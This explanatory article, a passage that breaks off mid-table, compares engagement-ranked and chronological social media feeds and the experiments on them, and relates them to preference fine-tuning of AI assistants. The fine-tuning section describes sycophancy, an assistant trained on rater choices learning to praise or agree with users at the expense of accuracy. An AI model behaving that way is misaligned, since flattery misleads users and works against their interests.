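# What chronological-feed and feed-control experiments reveal about training on stated versus revealed preferences

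## How feeds and AI assistants learn what people want

A social media feed is the stream of posts a person sees when they open a service such as Facebook, Instagram or X (Twitter until 2023). There are far more posts than anyone could read, so software has to choose some and put them in order. Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT have a similar problem, because an assistant could give many different replies to a request and they have to train it towards the ones people want. Both kinds of company can learn what people want by watching what they do (what they tap, how long they stay, whether they come back next month) or by asking them.

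Watching what people do and asking them what they want often give different answers. In large field experiments on feeds, researchers have replaced the usual ranking, which relies mainly on behaviour, with date order, survey answers or rules that users wrote themselves. Developers of assistants make a similar decision when they choose data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a general language model into an assistant with particular habits. How far the feed results can guide that decision depends on what each experiment measured, and a few definitions are needed to keep those measurements distinct.

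### What people choose and what they say

A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from behaviour such as clicking, staying or returning. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, whether in a survey, a setting or a written instruction. If a reader sees one headline about a celebrity paternity scandal and another offering personal finance tips, and opens the first, their revealed preference is for the scandal. The same reader may well say they want money advice if the app asks what it should show more of. An *ideal preference* is narrower than a stated preference, covering only what a person says they would want to choose, as opposed to what they expect to choose.

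The two headlines come from an experiment. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 52 news posts to 898 people and asked two questions about each post: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained separate models to predict the two answers. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend the finance tips, and the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend the scandal. Both answers are stated preferences, though, because even the "actual" one is a reader's own report of temptation rather than a record of clicks.

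Economists have mostly relied on what people do, rather than what they say, to learn what they want. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, which can be observed directly, unlike satisfaction. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that economists are wary of asking people partly because answers may not predict later behavior and people may tailor them to whoever is asking. A choice at least requires the chooser to give up some money or time.

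*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) acknowledges that inferring preferences from choices is reasonable in simple cases. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has shown a real preference. But the paper objects to treating every choice that way. It distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, meaning a person's actual interests, and names five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

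Their evidence on passive choice comes from four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. When new employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't object, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The employees' wishes are unlikely to have differed by that much. Feeds have defaults too. X opens on the ranked "For You" feed, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, so a user who stays on it has not necessarily chosen it.

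Impulse is the condition that matters most for the reader on the train, and Beshears and colleagues illustrate it with a numerical example. Suppose a person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. A task takes 4 units of effort now and gives 6 units of benefit one period later. A week ahead, both are halved, so the person weighs −2 against +3 and plans to do the task. When the time comes, the effort counts in full, the total is −4 + 3 = −1, and the person puts it off. The plan and the postponement are both choices, and they contradict each other, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which one should count.

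Psychologists often describe this conflict as one between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and reflective. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) applies the idea to feeds, arguing that engagement-based ranking favours emotionally charged and divisive posts because they appeal to System 1. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) uses it in a mathematical model of a user who decides after each item whether to keep scrolling. If System 1 plays no part in the decision, longer sessions mean happier users, which is roughly what platforms assume when they try to lengthen them. When System 1 makes some of the decisions, a long session may only mean that the user kept scrolling when, on reflection, they would have stopped.

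People's choices also depend on the options available to them. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines revealed preferences as choices among the options people notice, and contrasts them with the choices they would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Many users complain about heated online arguments but still join in, perhaps because they have nowhere calmer to go.

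What a feed offers also depends on what the user chose before, unlike the menu at an ice cream parlour. When a platform's predictions improve, its engineers cannot easily tell whether the software has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the ranking has taught users to behave in ways that raise the score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises this problem, which does not arise with a single purchase. These complications do not make survey answers correct by default. Beshears and colleagues include self-reports among six methods for identifying people's interests, and consider none of the six ideal.

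### How an engagement-based feed scores a post

*Engagement* means an action on one item: a like, a reply, a share, or the time a user spends viewing it. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with people from seven large platforms, describe the core of a typical ranking system as a linear combination of predicted engagements:

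score = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k | user, post)

P is the probability that this user will take action k on this post, which a machine-learning model estimates from the user's history. The weight wₖ is the value the company puts on that action. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, adds the results, and sorts the posts by the total.

X is the best-documented case, because the company publishes code. The accompanying description (X, 2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. Candidate posts come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search across the whole service. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August 2026 release, reports that a few thousand posts enter, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. After adding up each post's score, X makes some adjustments. For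 instance, it lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and reduces those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow to three quarters of their original value.

The August release also included the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The weights for negative reactions are much larger in size, at −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will react that way, not a count of other people's reactions, so one report does not wipe out 468 likes, as some readers concluded by dividing 234 by 0.5. X's engineers corrected them the next day. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so its weight must be large to affect the score at all.

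Suppose the software is comparing two posts for one user, a friend's holiday photo and another friend's jab at a politician. The probabilities below are invented. The weights are X's from August, except in the last column, where the reply weight drops from 5 to 2.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.077 |
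| Political jab | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.024 |

The photo's first score is 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.107. The jab scores higher because it is more likely to draw replies. With a reply weight of 2 the photo wins easily, and the order flips at a weight of about 3.8, even though the user's behaviour is the same throughout. Calling such a feed a readout of revealed preferences therefore goes a little too far, because the probabilities come from behaviour but somebody at the company decides how much a reply counts relative to a like.

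Companies often want the weights that bring the most people back in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues call finding them a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution, because testing even a small part of the possible combinations takes many large, long experiments. In practice the weights change considerably, so an experiment on "the algorithm" tests whichever weights were in force at the time. When Twitter released code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, according to a reading relayed by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. That made a reply worth 54 likes, compared with 10 in August 2026. By early December the "not interested" weight had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. The weight of a like had also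 risen, to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes had shrunk from about 86 to 79.

The 2023 formula also uses more than observed behavior, because pressing "not interested" deliberately tells the platform something. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight the formula gave such feedback but wanted more explicit and intuitive controls.

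A *chronological feed* shows posts newest first, usually only from accounts the user follows, and doesn't use predictions to order them. Of the two posts above, the later one comes first, whatever the user is likely to do about it. But experiments that compare the two feeds usually change more than the order. The ranked feed uses many factors besides predicted engagement, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the "chronological" version typically keeps some quality filters and some rules for variety. The difference between the groups is therefore the combined effect of all the differences between the two feeds.

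### How an assistant learns from comparisons

A language model fresh from its first round of training can continue a text plausibly, which is not the same as answering a question well. *Preference fine-tuning* is further training towards answers that people, or a model of people, prefer. The standard recipe starts with pairs. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such picks, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to read a request with an answer and return a single score, r. This rule connects the scores to the picks:

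P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Answer A calls the plan brilliant, and answer B points out that it leaves out the rent. If the reward model scores them r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, it predicts that about 73 in 100 people would choose A, because sigmoid(2 − 1) is about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. That is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, the training step raises r(B) and lowers r(A).

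In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a limit on how far the assistant can drift from where it started. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and apply the pairwise rule to the assistant directly.) If raters keep picking the praise, training makes the assistant more likely to praise. The bad version of this is called *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it.

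As with the feed, the system uses a prediction from past reactions as a proxy for what the person wants, then favours whatever scores highest. A developer can also combine several scores, such as one from paid raters' comparisons and one from users' thumbs-up clicks, and the weights then matter just as they did for the holiday photo. Unlike a feed, which sorts posts that other people have written, fine-tuning changes the model that writes the text.

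### Which signals count as which

The same kinds of evidence appear in both settings. The first four definitions in the table follow Cunningham and colleagues. The feed example in the last row assumes a *custom feed*, where a user or third party writes the ranking rule, as the social network Bluesky allows.

| Evidence | What it records | Feed example | Assistant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action on one item | Liking a post, or viewing it for 20 seconds | Copying an answer, or clicking thumbs-up |
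| Retention | Whether the user comes back over weeks or months | Opening the app next month | Still using the assistant next month |
| Item-level survey | A reply to a question about one item | "Do you want to see more like this?" | "Which of these two answers is better?" |
| User control | A setting or button that changes what comes later | Follow, mute, "show less" | Choosing a terser style |
| Written instruction | A wish in the user's own words | "More local news, no celebrity gossip" | "Don't praise my drafts" |

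Retention takes the longest to measure. Companies measure it by keeping a random group of users, a *holdout*, on an older or simpler system for months and comparing them with everyone else. Surveys and controls can look almost identical on the screen. The "Show less" button that Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes is a control, since pressing it temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it, but platforms have used nearly the same words in survey questions. Surveys and controls differ mostly in who answers. A survey typically goes to a random sample of users and posts, while a button collects the views only of users who choose to press it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the activity.

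A thumbs-up is explicit because the user means to pass judgement, unlike someone lingering on a post. By the definitions above it still counts as engagement, along with likes and upvotes, and people tend to give it within seconds of reading, before they can test the response in practice. Whether a signal is explicit is a separate question from whether it is reflective. Someone can cancel a subscription after a month of thought without stating any preference, while a user who taps "yes" on a survey question halfway down a feed states one with hardly any reflection. Milli and colleagues treat survey answers as the more reflective signal, which is reasonable for their own participants, who filled in a questionnaire away from the feed, but less so for people answering a pop-up.

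Assignment to a chronological feed fits nowhere in the table, because the people assigned to it have neither chosen it nor said that they want it. Some authors still count it as a stated preference. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) gives "all posts from those they follow" as an example of recommending by stated preferences. This is partly right, because following an account is a user control, but it's a coarse one. A person who follows a colleague for work news also gets the colleague's opinions on football. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking algorithm might be selecting exactly the posts from followed accounts that the user would have chosen with finer control.

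People spend less time on a chronological feed, but time spent is also behaviour, so this doesn't show what they would say they want. Experiments of this kind bear on stated preferences only when researchers also measure something else, such as which feed people choose once they are free to switch, or what they answer about individual posts. Milli and colleagues mixed tweets from each participant's ranked and chronological timelines and asked, for each tweet, whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it.

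## Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In September 2020, researchers switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one until December 23. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* how this affected the time people spent on the platforms, the posts they saw and their political views. Some commentators have treated the results as evidence that people dislike chronological feeds.

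The experiment was part of a larger project by academics and researchers at Meta, which owns both services. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an announcement from Guess's university. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the collaboration as an independent assessor, called the studies rigorous, but Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) quotes him as saying that Meta's influence over the agenda reduced the researchers' independence.

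### Who took part

In August and September 2020, adults in the United States saw a survey invitation at the top of their feeds. About 14.6 million Facebook users saw one, and by Iyer's figures 1.3% of them agreed to take part. They consented to five surveys and to sharing their activity on the platform, and the researchers also invited them to let software track their activity elsewhere online. The enrolment survey took about ten minutes and was unpaid, according to the 2020 Election Research Project's *Survey Questionnaires* (2023). The final sample for the chronological-feed experiment was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The researchers randomly assigned them to either a chronological feed or their usual feed.

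People who volunteer for five surveys about politics are not typical users. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on another of the project's experiments, which recruited participants through the same kind of invitation. Half of those participants had a college degree, and they used Facebook more than the average user.

The researchers corrected for this by weighting. Suppose daily users make up 80% of the sample but only 60% of all monthly users (both numbers are invented). Each daily user's answers then count for 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 of a person, and each less frequent user's answers count for 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The researchers based the real weights on several characteristics at once, including predicted ideology, number of friends, number of political pages followed and days active. The weighted result estimates what the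 change would do to the average eligible user, which statisticians call the population average treatment effect. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much people enjoy filling in surveys.

The chronological feed ran from 24 September to 23 December, with the election on 3 November. Participants answered five surveys: two before the switch, one in October and two after the election. The surveys covered political attitudes, knowledge and participation, while the platforms' logs recorded time spent, likes, comments, reshares and the posts each person saw. Before the data came in, the researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, knowledge of the campaign and participation in it.

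### Less time, and a different mix of posts

Chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Iyer's primer gives a much larger reduction on Facebook, 73% less time per day, which looks like a misreading. The same primer, describing a companion experiment, reports that the control group spent 73% *more* time on Facebook than the average monthly user in the United States. A 20% fall from that level would still leave people with chronological feeds spending about 38% more time on Facebook than the average user.

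Some of that time went to other apps. Iyer reports that people with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok (2.19 extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (5.63 extra hours). Over thirteen weeks, that is about 10 more minutes a week on TikTok and 26 on YouTube. People with chronological feeds also liked, commented and reshared less on both Facebook and Instagram.

It is hard to call the posts in the chronological feeds simply better or worse. Guess and colleagues found more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they also found that uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences increased. The share of posts from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.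 The remaining share grew from about 26% to 33%.

The chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources, meaning accounts with at least two reports for misinformation, by about 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Facebook, these sources supplied only about 2.6% of what people saw under the usual ranking, so a 70% rise takes them to roughly 4.4%. If the number of posts people viewed on Facebook fell by about 20%, in line with the time they spent there, people still saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36).

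Cunningham and colleagues point out that Facebook's ranked feed also included measures of quality, and that people who work on ranking generally find that quality and engagement conflict, especially for political and health content. The chronological feed may well have shown more untrustworthy posts because it lost much of that quality control, and fewer uncivil ones because it lost the engagement predictions. The increase in untrustworthy posts therefore doesn't show that predicting engagement keeps out misinformation.

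### No detectable effect on political views

Researchers had both hopes and worries about date order, but the surveys showed no significant change in polarization on issues, affective polarization (the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other), political knowledge or participation, including self-reported voting.

A small effect may exist even when a result isn't statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more on their main attitude measures. Their Facebook sample was about the same size as the chronological-feed experiment's, so that experiment probably had similar precision on Facebook. If answers on a 100-point warmth scale had an SD of 25 points, 0.12 SD would be 3 points.

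Guess and colleagues give reasons for caution, which Iyer summarizes. Three months may be too short, and the United States may not resemble other countries. The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so an inflammatory article that ranking showed to a friend could reach a participant's chronological feed if the friend shared it. A later experiment on X also suggests that turning ranking off may not undo the effects of turning it on.

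Meta made stronger claims in its public statements about the project than the researchers were willing to make. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic team, said the papers' conclusions "don't support all of those statements", Platformer reported in *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. In any case, political attitudes are different from preferences about feeds, since a person can dislike a feed enough to leave it without changing their mind about either party.

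Two companion experiments on Facebook, each with about 23,000 people over the same three months, kept the ranking algorithm but changed the posts it ranked. In one, the researchers removed every reshared post. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 5%, from 73% above the average monthly user's to 64% above, and people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Polarization didn't change, but participants knew less about the news. In the Princeton SPIA announcement, Guess attributes this to reshared posts coming more often from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

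In the other experiment, Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, cutting their share of the feed from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably. Participants were more likely than the control group to comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw. Time on Facebook hardly changed (−0.02 SD, not significant), whereas the chronological feed had reduced it by a fifth. A plausible reason is that the ranking still favored the most engaging of the remaining posts.

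### Meta's emergency changes

While the experiment ran, Meta made emergency "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 of these changes and object that Guess and colleagues did not report them. If the changes left the control group's ranked feed with less misinformation than usual, the chronological feed would look worse by comparison than it would in an ordinary year.

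To estimate the size of the problem, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of links to news sites. They classified the sites using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than before and after that period. They conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

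The emergency changes might explain only part of the difference between the feeds. In the original result, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which makes it 69% higher in the chronological one (1 / (1 − 0.409) = 1.69). Suppose the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed. Without them, the chronological feed's share would still have been 29% higher than the ranked feed's (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.29). But about 40 of the experiment's 90 days came before the election. If the cut applied only to the other 50, the chronological feed's share would have been about 47% higher.

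This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the drop they were trying to measure. Still, the original finding is probably right about the direction of the effect but wrong about its size.

*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism with an editorial. The editors wrote that Meta's emergency efforts may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Courthouse News reported that the original researchers replied in an eLetter on the journal's site. They had already acknowledged in their 2023 paper that results might differ if Facebook ranked posts differently. Bagchi and colleagues don't think that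 acknowledgment is enough, because the comparison feed changed partway through the study.

Random assignment protects the comparison with that autumn's feed, because both groups were studied over the same weeks. The result is harder to apply to other periods. Some Facebook employees have said the company later dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth. If the measures did reduce use, people on an ordinary ranked feed would have spent more time than this control group did, and the gap would have been somewhat wider than 20%.

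Facebook has changed its ranked feed since late 2020. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news outlets' posts with reactions to posts from companies such as Walmart and Netflix, and attributes a drop in news visibility to these later changes.

### What the companies found in their own tests

Two years earlier, in February 2018, a Facebook researcher ran a similar experiment without asking for volunteers, turning off nearly all ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first reported it from leaked documents, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the findings at length. People engaged less and hid 50% more posts. They also scrolled for longer in search of something interesting and saw more advertisements as they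 did, so Facebook made more money from them.

Cunningham and colleagues, citing the company's internal documents, say that time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. It could have fallen despite the extra scrolling if people spent less time on other things, such as watching videos or writing comments.

The increase in hidden posts is better evidence of dissatisfaction than the drop in time spent, because people mostly hide posts they don't want to see. But they hid more partly because of which posts they were shown. With ranking off, people saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. The Facebook researcher noted that the company normally suppresses such posts heavily because users complain about them.

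Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the pool of posts Facebook drew on in the 2020 experiment makes sense only when ranked. In date order, a cousin's wedding photos compete with every post from every group the user once joined, and nothing limits people who post all day. Users might have hidden far fewer posts in a chronological feed of their friends' own posts.

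Twitter's version lasted much longer. When the company introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on a chronological feed. This holdout still had nearly two million daily active accounts when Huszár, Hardt and colleagues studied it for *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Its members saw only tweets and retweets from accounts they followed, whereas the ranked timeline also included some tweets from other accounts. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) analysed the holdout's activity in November 2021. Cunningham and colleagues take the figure of about 38% fewer impressions (appearances of a tweet on a user's screen) per day from that paper's data.

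| Test | Who had date order | Period | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 0.05% of users | First 10 days | Time −3%, still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | Some of 23,000 volunteers | Average over 3 months | Time −20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | Some of 21,000 volunteers | Average over 3 months | Time −10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | 1% of users | One month, 5 years on | Impressions −38% per day |

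We can't read the last column as a trend, because it mixes impressions with minutes and the feeds differed. Twitter's result helps address one doubt about the others. Facebook's participants lost a feed they were used to, so irritation at the change might explain some of their drop in use. People in Twitter's holdout had never had the ranked timeline, and they also saw much less content.

Huszár and colleagues note that the holdout has its own limits. Its members still saw tweets that other people had found and shared through ranked timelines, so the measured differences are probably too small. Twitter also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranked timeline kept changing.

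Findings from Twitter partly contradict those from Facebook on political content. Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased the reach of tweets from every major party they examined in seven countries, in some cases to three times the chronological figure. On Facebook, political content made up a larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one. Reach and share of the feed are different measures, but ranking evidently doesn't affect political content the same way everywhere.

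Bandy and Lazovich found that abusive tweets that didn't break Twitter's rules appeared at a slightly lower rate on ranked timelines, but in greater total numbers because people there saw more tweets overall. Under date order, the rate was about 8% higher but impressions were 38% lower, which works out to roughly a third fewer such tweets per day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

### Whether people hate chronological feeds

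Much of the commentary has treated lower use as evidence that users find the chronological feed worse. The subtitle of Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* is "Users mostly hate them". Techdirt wrote of the 2018 test that "people hated it". Munger, a commentator on the 2020 papers, inferred directly from the fall in time spent that date order gives people an inferior experience.

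Lower engagement was almost certain, though, because a feed built to predict what people will act on should get more action than one that isn't. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, an outside researcher who had written down forecasts in advance recalls expecting chronological ranking to reduce engagement for much the same reason. The drop confirms that predictive ranking increased engagement, but it doesn't show whether users were glad of that ranking.

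The chronological feed may really have been worse. Someone who follows 300 accounts and has ten minutes to read might miss the news of a friend's baby below forty posts from a hobby group, and start opening the app less often. The posts that users hid in 2018 suggest this. Several platforms also told Cunningham and colleagues that in tests lasting months or years, people on chronological feeds also had lower retention. Returning to an app the next month is at least a more considered choice than scrolling to the next post, although habit plays a part in it too.

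People may also have finished sooner. A feed that draws on followed accounts has an end, or at least a point where the user recognises yesterday's posts and stops. Someone who learns everything they wanted to know in eight minutes instead of ten has spent 20% less time and lost nothing. Or the ranked feed may have been harder to stop scrolling than the chronological one, for the System 1 reasons that apply to the celebrity headline. In that case, people would have been happy to give up some of the time they no longer spent on the feed.

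The move to TikTok and YouTube doesn't settle whether the chronological feed was worse. Users might have gone there because they were bored, or because they had finished with Instagram and still had time to kill. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People likewise spent less time on those sites and more on social media that the extension didn't cover. Few people would say that hiding toxic posts makes a feed worse, so this pattern isn't a reliable sign of a bad feed.

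The obvious remedy is to ask people whether they were satisfied, but neither the abstract by Guess and colleagues nor Iyer's longer account of their results mentions an answer to that question. Nyhan and colleagues do describe a rule for stopping the project early if some measures of individual welfare changed much more than expected, but that rule was a safeguard for participants and doesn't show which feed they liked.

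Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made the most direct statement on satisfaction in a question-and-answer session reported by Social Media Today. He said that Instagram had tested a feed limited to accounts people follow several times, and that users given this feed opened the app less and less and, on average, reported less satisfaction with it over time.

This is evidence for the "worse feed" explanation and against the idea that people were just finishing sooner. However, it is a company executive's summary, without published numbers, of tests whose results favour the company's commercial interest. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes rarely shift user satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect, so it would help to know how large the drop was and how long the tests ran.

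Mosseri's description also suggests that more than the feed changed for these users. As they used Instagram less, their friends received fewer likes, comments and messages and began using it less too, which would make the app duller for everyone. The average also combined different reactions, since some users forgot they had the new feed while others were happy with it. Instagram offers a Following feed as an option.

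## Switching X's algorithm on and off in 2023

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram gave chronological feeds to people who had used ranked feeds for years, and their political views didn't detectably change. Ranking may have little effect on political views, or it may have changed them long before the experiments, and three months of a chronological feed couldn't undo that. To tell which, researchers need to study people who start with a chronological feed and then switch to a ranked one.

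Four academics ran such an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching ranking on moved users' opinions slightly to the right, while switching it off had no detectable effect on their opinions. It also reports that ranking changed which accounts people followed, so a follow may partly reflect the algorithm as well as what the user wants.

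### Who switched and who stayed

X had two tabs at the time, a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". Anyone could use either, so the researchers could pay people to stay on one tab without X's cooperation. This avoided doubts like those about Meta's influence over the 2020 project, but it also left the researchers without X's logs.

The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and 4,965 completed a second one about seven weeks later. They earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and completing the second survey. Their average age was about 50, and Democrats (46%) outnumbered Republicans (21%).

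Before the study, 76% of participants were using "For you", the default, and 24% had chosen "Following". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, which produced four groups based on their original and assigned feeds.

| Feed before the study | Assigned feed | People | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 | Nothing |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 | Ranking switched on |
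| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 | Nothing |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 | Ranking switched off |

The researchers compared the 580 users with the 626 to find the effect of switching ranking on, and the 1,841 with the 1,918 to find the effect of switching it off.

Some participants didn't keep to their assigned feed. The researchers still counted them in their assigned group, an approach called *intention-to-treat*. Excluding them could have biased the results, because the people who switch feeds are not a random selection. Someone who dislikes "For you" might go back to "Following", for example, and excluding such people would leave the algorithmic group with too many who like ranking.

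This approach usually understates effects. If a feed moved opinions by 10 points among people who used it, but 15% of the people assigned to it never used it, the average effect for the whole group would be 8.5 points.

In the second survey, 85.38% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some had also installed a browser extension that recorded which tab they were on, and 89.15% of those were on the tab for their assigned feed. The similar figures make the self-reports fairly believable. Gauthier and colleagues also estimated the effects on people who complied, and the results were very similar.

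### Opinions moved in only one direction

The researchers combined related survey questions into indexes. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative answers or lower well-being.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| All attitudes on policy and current news | 0.124 | 0.017 |
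| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |
| Low well-being | 0.033 | 0.010 |

Only the first five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. With so many outcomes, one or two might look significant by chance. The index of all attitudes guards against this. Its P value was 0.004, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear about 4 times in 1,000 if ranking had no effect.

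An effect of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Of the people switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

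In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, communication researcher Judith Möller called the effects small and saw no proof that X can fundamentally change political attitudes. Media coverage typically affects which issues people find important more than it affects stable attitudes such as party identification, and these results follow that pattern.

A shortage of data doesn't explain why switching off had no detectable effect, since that comparison included three times as many people as the one for switching on. The 95% confidence interval for switching off's effect on all attitudes, calculated from the published P value, runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD. So if switching off did move opinions back to the left, it probably moved them by no more than 0.03 SD, whereas the interval for switching on starts at 0.04 SD.

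The asymmetry is less certain for engagement. The interval for switching the algorithm on runs from 0.03 to 0.25 SD, and the one for switching it off runs from −0.12 to 0.01. A gain of 0.08 from switching on and a loss of 0.08 from switching off would fit both intervals. Switching the algorithm off may therefore reduce engagement about as much as switching it on raises it, even though switching it off doesn't reverse its effect on opinions.

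### How ranking changed the list of follows

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts in each participant's two tabs, regardless of which tab they were assigned. Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to label the posts by political leaning and account type, and checked samples of the labels against human judgements. The categories overlap, since an activist's post can also be conservative.

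| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
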